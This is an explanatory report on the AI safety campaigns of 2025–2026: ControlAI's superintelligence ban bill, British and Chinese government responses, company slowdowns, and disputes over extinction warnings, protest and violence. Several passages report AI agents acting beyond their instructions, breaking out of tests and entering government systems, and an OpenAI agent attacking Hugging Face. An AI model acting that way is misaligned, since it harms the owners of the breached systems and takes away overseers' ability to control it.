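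In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, and 11 colleagues from three parties tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had written, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

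In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, its published draft, superintelligence means an AI able to cause serious damage to national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and the government. This avoids having to compare an AI with human intelligence. To stop such a system before anyone builds it, the drafters also target what they call precursors:

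- **Dangerous skills.** These include hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing weapons, when an AI can do them without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a model materially better at one of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence.
- **Automated AI research.** Companies could not pursue AI that runs a substantial part of AI research unless a person approved each important stage in advance.
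- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to record who used their AI chips and for what.

Under the draft, an individual could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the American bill from Sanders and Casar. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have its model destroyed. Like the American bill, the draft covers much more than superintelligence, and it could affect work that Google DeepMind already does in London.

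*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement. The number of signatories is impressive for so drastic a policy, but they are still a small minority of Parliament. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without its support. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

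### What the British government did instead

In December 2025, UK ministers argued that existing rules already covered AI, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. That month Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer that people disagreed about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

By October 2026 Narayan was minister for AI and much more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. He announced plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm, and said the government might strengthen the cybersecurity bill to deal with loss of control. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber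 threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith's (2026) critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would commit members to human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public.

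The promised AI bill had still not appeared. Burnham wanted countries to agree common principles first, and the government had no timetable for its own law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, saying that no one country could pass an AI law and that such a law might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

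Reynolds's worry about access has some basis. Smith cites research that companies released 7% of models later in Britain than in the United States, or withheld them from Britain. The figure for the European Union, which already has a comprehensive AI law, was 11%. If the law caused the whole difference, Europeans lost prompt access to about one more release in 25, which is a real loss but far short of being cut off.

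Campaigners can claim some influence over these choices. Sobel had argued in July that Britain's G20 presidency must include AI safety. The September letter repeated this, and Burnham then put AI at the top of the agenda. The government also chose to amend the same cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend seven months earlier. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office.

Yet ministers gave other reasons. Burnham cited the AI Security Institute, his conversations with the heads of AI companies, and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools. Narayan cited agents that act beyond their instructions. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop", and pointed to agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems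 (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Even Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, used the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face to make her case when she spoke to Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

The incidents are therefore the more likely reason the government acted when it did. ControlAI had already given worried legislators a statement to sign and an amendment to support, so they had something specific to ask for when the incidents happened. Ministers accepted the parts that fitted their own plans and rejected the ban.

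### Canada, Germany and China

ControlAI has since copied its British method in Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country. Miotti reported in March 2026 that they had briefed more than 100 legislators across the two countries, up from about 50 two months earlier. He also said that ControlAI's work had led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

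ControlAI reported these results itself. Bourgon received his invitation two months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so the book may have helped too. Canadian legislators heard witnesses from three organisations that all wanted superintelligence halted or banned, which shows how closely the campaigns overlapped. For Germany, ControlAI reports briefings but no hearings.

Chinese officials gave mixed signals. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" when asked about an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Two months later an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance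 face?*, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The Qiushi essay matters to Western campaigners because opponents of a pause often argue that China would keep developing AI anyway. But no known evidence links the essay to the campaigners' work, and its publication in a party journal does not commit China to a pause.

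### How the company leaders changed their position

The AI companies conceded almost nothing to campaigners in 2025. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign FLI's October statement, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded publicly to the hunger strikers. Google answered the letter PauseAI organised, but only to defend its safety record.

Hassabis moved first, saying at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in, as Lord Hunt told the Lords. Michaël Trazzi had demanded something similar on his hunger strike four months earlier, but Hassabis's offer also depended on other countries, which made it much less likely that he would ever have to act.

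Amodei went further in September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a coordinated slowdown, an idea that Altman and Musk endorsed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 23 September technology executives also urged the United Nations to act.

Some employees of the AI companies wanted much more. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several endorsed the proposed American ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

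Anthropic then acted alone. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making AI more capable.

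This was a real but small concession. In 2023, FLI had asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months, whereas one company was now delaying one training run for about a quarter of that time and continuing its smaller experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The precedent may matter more than the time gained, because a leading company has shown that it can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals.

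### Did outside pressure change the companies?

Campaigners had been asking for a coordinated halt since 2023, and the executives' proposal in 2026 was closer to this than anything the industry had offered before. A year of petitions and protests had also made it easier for a chief executive to talk about slowing down without seeming eccentric. Some of the companies' own researchers had signed FLI's statement, and the companies had good reason to listen to them because such researchers are scarce.

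The timing, however, makes it less likely that the campaigns prompted Amodei's call. The book, the hunger strikes and the October statement came about a year before it, and the companies kept racing for most of that year. More immediate pressures built up in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Coxon's resignation led the news. Models also became much better at hacking and at AI research, which made the old warnings less hypothetical to the people building the models.

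Amodei's own account doesn't entirely fit this explanation. He gave security and alignment as the reasons for Anthropic's delay and said no incident had prompted it. He had also been warning about the technology for years. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in January 2026 he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He may have needed little persuading that the danger was real, and acted once he thought it was close.

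Self-interest could have played a part too. A coordinated slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic had some of the most capable models. But protecting a lead doesn't explain why it would delay its own training while competitors continued, unless it expected the trust it gained to be worth the delay.

On balance, the evidence suggests that developments inside the industry did more to change the agenda than the campaigns of 2025 did. The campaigners can most plausibly claim to have kept a policy in public view until executives had their own reasons to want it.

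### A lawsuit built on the leaders' warnings

When executives said publicly that their technology could threaten humanity, they gave their opponents an argument to use against them. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders.

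The plaintiffs in the lawsuit want a judge to order what neither Congress nor the British government has been willing to order. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could make executives more careful about what they admit, and campaigners would then lose some of their best material. But if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, those might show whether the companies discussed the campaigns when they decided to slow down.

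## Why did people working on AI safety disagree over confident warnings and mass protest?

People who agreed that AI might kill everyone still disagreed about whether to tell the public that extinction was nearly certain, and whether to build a mass movement against AI companies. Events since 2025 support one of the campaigners' claims, that politicians will listen to someone who speaks plainly about extinction. There is much less evidence that claiming near-certainty helps. Both sides made some correct predictions about mass protest, but by December 2026 neither street protest nor quiet advice had produced a binding limit on superintelligence.

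### The case for plain speaking

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) accused many of his colleagues of cowardice, especially those working on policy in Washington. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if a researcher sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, a senator will treat the belief as shameful.

He described a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

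Soares also blamed caution for the fate of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend who helped write the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares pointed out that politicians such as Cruz and Vance still discussed AI rules in terms of competition with China or big companies protecting themselves. He thought a bill that mainly required annual safety reports gave them no reason to think anyone feared extinction, and could make its supporters look "fishy".

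The friend was right about what could pass, since Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a few months after Soares's post. But SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, so Soares could answer that it isn't worth softening the message to pass such a law.

His best evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The success rate was high, but the sample was tiny, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

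Soares uses "courage" to mean stating your own view of the danger without disguising it, though you can still be polite. He isn't asking everyone to announce near-certain doom. One commenter, who disagreed with him about much else, agreed and suggested saying confidently that the threat is real and that society is doing too little about it. Another warned against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots.

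It would therefore be dishonest for a researcher who puts the risk at 10% to predict certain death, or for one who puts it at 95% to call it a remote possibility. Both can follow Soares's advice and still disagree about which of them should discuss the risk on television.

### The case against near-certainty

According to Collier, most researchers who worry about AI are less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, and expect people to get several chances to catch AIs misbehaving. Some welcomed Yudkowsky and Soares's book anyway, because anything that made the public care about AI risk seemed useful. Collier disagrees, since different beliefs about the danger lead to different policies. Governments have reason to monitor even small clusters of chips if one AI will suddenly become unstoppable, but research on detecting and containing AIs is worth much more if several will improve gradually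 over years.

Confident forecasters also lose credibility when they are wrong. Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks had much potential, and has admitted the mistake. Collier complains that Yudkowsky kept the same conclusion even though AI developed in a way he hadn't expected. The book gives no date for the catastrophe, so it can't be proved wrong on timing. Other campaigners have been less careful. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI saw a credible risk within one to three years. If those years pass without a catastrophe, her opponents will probably quote her, even though the risk may have been real.

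In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris says he would support a weaker claim: it is unclear whether humanity will survive, developers should have to make extinction extremely unlikely, and they are not on track to do so. He also has doubts about Yudkowsky and Soares as public representatives of AI safety, because he thinks they know little about experimental work on AI and sometimes strike researchers as "blowhards". Still, he wants more people to read the book, because he knows of nothing half as good for lay readers. One reader replied that its success would increase demand for more moderate authors rather than reduce it.

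MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. He feared that people who accepted the book's message would neglect the easier measures or accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so much that a few people could seize power. Others might give up because they think governments will never agree to a decades-long ban. He said this last worry would not justify misleading anyone, and he was unsure whether the authors' campaign did more good than harm.

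MacAskill had met one person who may have been put off by confident warnings. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that this was largely because of an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in 2023. The evidence is one conversation and a guess, but a donor on that scale could outspend the whole protest movement. Donations to MIRI, however, went up after the book came out.

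The argument over certainty also hid how much the two sides agreed on. MacAskill criticized the book, but he thought the situation was "f-ing crazy" and wanted society to have the option of slowing down. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had read his criticism as contentment with the way things were going. After Shlegeris challenged him, Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, though he still thought most readers would have made the same mistake.

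### How politicians responded

The best test of blunt language came from British legislators, more than 100 of whom signed ControlAI's statement even though it mentioned extinction. García Martínez found that a politician's background in computing or experience with problems like climate change mattered more in briefings than party, despite having expected Labour and Conservative briefings to feel quite different.

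The signatures show that naming extinction doesn't drive all politicians away. ControlAI didn't try a milder statement, so the signatures don't show that one would have attracted fewer politicians. The statement also doesn't say how likely extinction is, so the signatures don't show how politicians would respond to a warning that it is nearly certain.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls that some American politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres. He answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He doesn't name them and says only that his words may have had an effect. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he and Soares met Bernie Sanders in February 2026, a month before Sanders and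 Ocasio-Cortez proposed their halt to data centres.

### Pressure from outside or influence inside

AI safety researchers had once avoided publicity partly because they feared starting an AI race. That fear had some basis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of extinction but, Transformer reports, also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insiders' quiet work with parts of Biden's executive order, testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, and the recruitment of leading researchers to Britain's AI Security Institute. But Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its rules.

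PauseAI's leaders think the insiders lacked the backing of voters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that a politician can believe every word of an expert briefing and still do nothing, because acting means fighting a powerful industry for no electoral reward. Fournes compares this with his former work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money when everyone else does will keep his clients, but one who loses alone may be ruined. On this view, a visible movement shows worried politicians that they would not be acting alone.

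Holly Elmore of PauseAI US also wants protests to stigmatize building AGI. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she argued for doing this with large crowds, without disruption or violence.

ControlAI's experience only partly supports the idea that politicians need public backing before they act. It won nearly all its British signatures through personal briefings and very few through emails from the public. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and PauseAI is concerned with harder decisions. Its leaders concede that countries have agreed bans without mass movements before, as with human cloning, but reply that far more money is at stake in AI.

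Two weeks before the book came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest argument against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expected people to join because they worried about jobs or the environment, or disliked technology companies, and then to pull the movement towards those causes. He also argued that useful safety policies change as the technology does, while a movement's members tend to see any change in its demands as betrayal. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so an AI safety movement would find it harder to change its demands than road-safety campaigners, who can point to the number of deaths when they switch from seat belts to speed limits.

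Leicht also thought organised protest would make genuine public concern look manufactured and would embarrass experts who still had access to officials. He preferred narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has linked AI policy to child protection.

Campaigners shared his fear of polarisation. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement had to avoid becoming polarised like American climate policy "at all costs". In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but not among conservatives, though Trump's support for the AI industry may explain the difference better than protest does. Americans are still less divided over policy. Democrats and Republicans were only nine points apart in the Data for Progress poll on Sanders and Casar's proposal.

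A pause might also help the least careful developers. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whose argument appears in the wiki article *Holly Elmore*, predicted that if only some countries paused, illegal laboratories in those countries would secretly use computers elsewhere and emphasize safety much less. Da Rui and Fournes answer that they want a binding treaty, never a pause by one country alone. Belrose's objection is therefore stronger against a national pause, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, than against a treaty, though a treaty would be much harder to achieve.

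MacAskill leaned slightly towards thinking that faster progress in 2025 was good. He reasoned that society would recognize the danger sooner, and that AI that could improve itself would arrive while computing power was still scarce, which would slow its improvement. He said he kept changing his mind about this.

### Working for Anthropic

The most personal quarrel was over Anthropic, whose leaders present it as the careful AI company. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Elmore's verdict was "Sellout", as quoted in *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

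People who agree with Elmore think talented, well-meaning staff help a dangerous company advance and make it look respectable. A contributor to *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a discussion among effective altruists, criticised people who saw a double-digit chance that the companies would kill everyone but stayed friendly with the companies or took salaries from them. De Simone objects to dividing the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all are in the same race.

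The opposing argument is that somebody will build these systems, so it should be people who care about safety. Employees also have influence that protesters lack. Transformer reports that they have persuaded companies to devote significant computing power to alignment research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated incidents involving their models.

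Both sides could cite Jacob Coxon's resignation that September. People took his warning seriously because he had worked at Anthropic. But Duncan (2026) points out in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay hostile to the AI safety movement, that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the work that makes large models capable. Nobody knows whether his warning slowed AI more than his work sped it up.

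### Why large funders kept their distance

In mid-2026 the leaders of PauseAI's global network expected to run out of money by October. Large donors were generally reluctant to give, with FLI the main exception. Most explanations for this reluctance come from the donors' advisers and critics rather than the donors themselves.

Leicht urged them to clearly distance themselves from movement-building. He reported that senior Trump officials were already tracking where safety groups got their money and dismissing advice they could trace to the field's major funders. A donor who paid for both a think tank and a street protest would give those officials another reason to ignore the think tank.

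Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the field rarely tries anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. That standard makes it hard for a new movement to start, because the proof could only come from a movement that already had funding. Da Rui and Fournes admit that their fundraising could draw money away from better work, and that this would be hard to detect.

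### Which predictions came true

| Who | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, mid-2025 | A real chance that politicians, journalists and neighbours would take extinction seriously by the end of the year | Partly right. About 100 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by then, but the US government was still fighting state AI laws |
| Leicht, September 2025 | Other causes would take over the movement | Partly right. The invitation to Pull the Plug's march in December 2026 left out extinction, but PauseAI UK kept it central and drew a larger crowd |
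| Leicht, September 2025 | A movement would get stuck on outdated demands | Right about PauseAI's proposed limit on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which companies passed long ago |
| Leicht, September 2025 | Protest would damage expert advocates | No clear sign of it. In 2026 senators from both parties worked on a safety bill, and British ministers sought new powers |
| Da Rui and Fournes, mid-2026 | A shock would bring a surge of support that a prepared movement could use | Partly right. Tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's campaign after Coxon resigned, but only about 1,000 marched in London |

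### Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Within days of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, supporters of the AI industry blamed the campaigners for it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He also called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan blamed an ideology "backed by billions" and called the suspect a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies.

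Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose. The Altman case offers some evidence for this. Federal officials allege that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction". If he wrote it, the idea probably helped him choose a target and justify the attack, even if psychosis was also a cause, as his lawyer says.

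Yudkowsky replied that violence could not prevent extinction, even if someone abandoned all morals, because AI development doesn't depend on any one company or person. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips instead, and if a researcher died before making the next advance, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He argued that only a law enforced everywhere could work, and that violence would lose the public sympathy needed to pass one. He distinguished such violence from his own proposal that states be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, because a state can announce that rule in advance and anyone can avoid the force by obeying it.

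His reasoning is sound, but it applies only to people who think clearly about consequences, and Weiss-Blatt is worried about those who don't. His stronger argument is that a belief can be true even if someone might use it to justify violence. If extinction is a real possibility, keeping quiet about it is risky too.

People online reminded Krishnan that AI executives have also warned of disaster. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, thought that nobody was morally responsible for violence they hadn't encouraged. But he saw no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as more of a cause than the belief that rich men were blocking regulation. His example was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had donated $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI rules. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from West Point's counterterrorism centre, describes a similar pattern in earlier attacks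 on technology, in which people saw concentrated harm, no institution that would listen, and someone visible to blame.

Violence over AI can also stem from grievances other than extinction risk. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have led to few attacks on oil executives.

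Campaigners can reduce the danger without hiding what they believe. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps to run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community but that preventing radicalisation had to be a constant effort. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had already parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as head of public engagement, when clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* recommends toning down the language more generally, though this is easier for people who think extinction is possible than for those who think it is nearly certain.

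### The marketing and distraction objections

People outside the field often suspect that AI companies themselves promote the fear of extinction, a suspicion evident in the title of Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*. A product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable, and rules to contain it could burden small companies more than large ones.

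This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's warning, but it doesn't explain why other people give the same warning. MIRI and PauseAI want to shut down the work that makes the companies valuable. Coxon wrote in his resignation note that AI developers sincerely feared killing everyone, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president helped pay for a campaign against AI regulation.

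The other common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Brian Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urges those who care about such harms to resist the "AI safety" banner. He fears it will produce a bureaucracy of technical tests that never questions how companies collect people's data.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people care less about immediate harms, which counts against one version of this complaint. But Chen is worried about institutions, and the experiments didn't test whether a government that sets up a laboratory to look for rogue AI then spends less on protecting privacy or preventing discrimination. Campaigners reply that the immediate harms and the risk of catastrophe come from the same companies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people who protest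 about jobs or surveillance may also fear a machine takeover.

Campaigners also have a tactical reason to start with present harms. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post for effective altruists, points instead to the 89% of British people who want an independent AI regulator with real powers. Leicht's warning applies to this approach, because a campaign that opens with popular worries may win laws that do nothing about superintelligence.

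### Who has changed position

Some of the biggest changes of mind came before the campaigns of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares had treated mass persuasion as a distraction for most of their careers before they took it up. Shlegeris, by contrast, moved away from their argument, having made a similar case about five years before he reviewed their book.

Since then, people have changed their tactics more than their estimates of the risk. Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike, organised a lawful march in San Francisco in March 2026. Stop AI dropped its most frightening slogans. Leicht still opposed a popular movement in 2026, but he conceded to Transformer that insiders had become very distant from everyone else and that he had no solution. Amodei, whose company many insiders had joined, publicly called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026.

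Yudkowsky has not softened his forecast. He wrote in April 2026 that if somebody shut down 5% of AI research, "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time."
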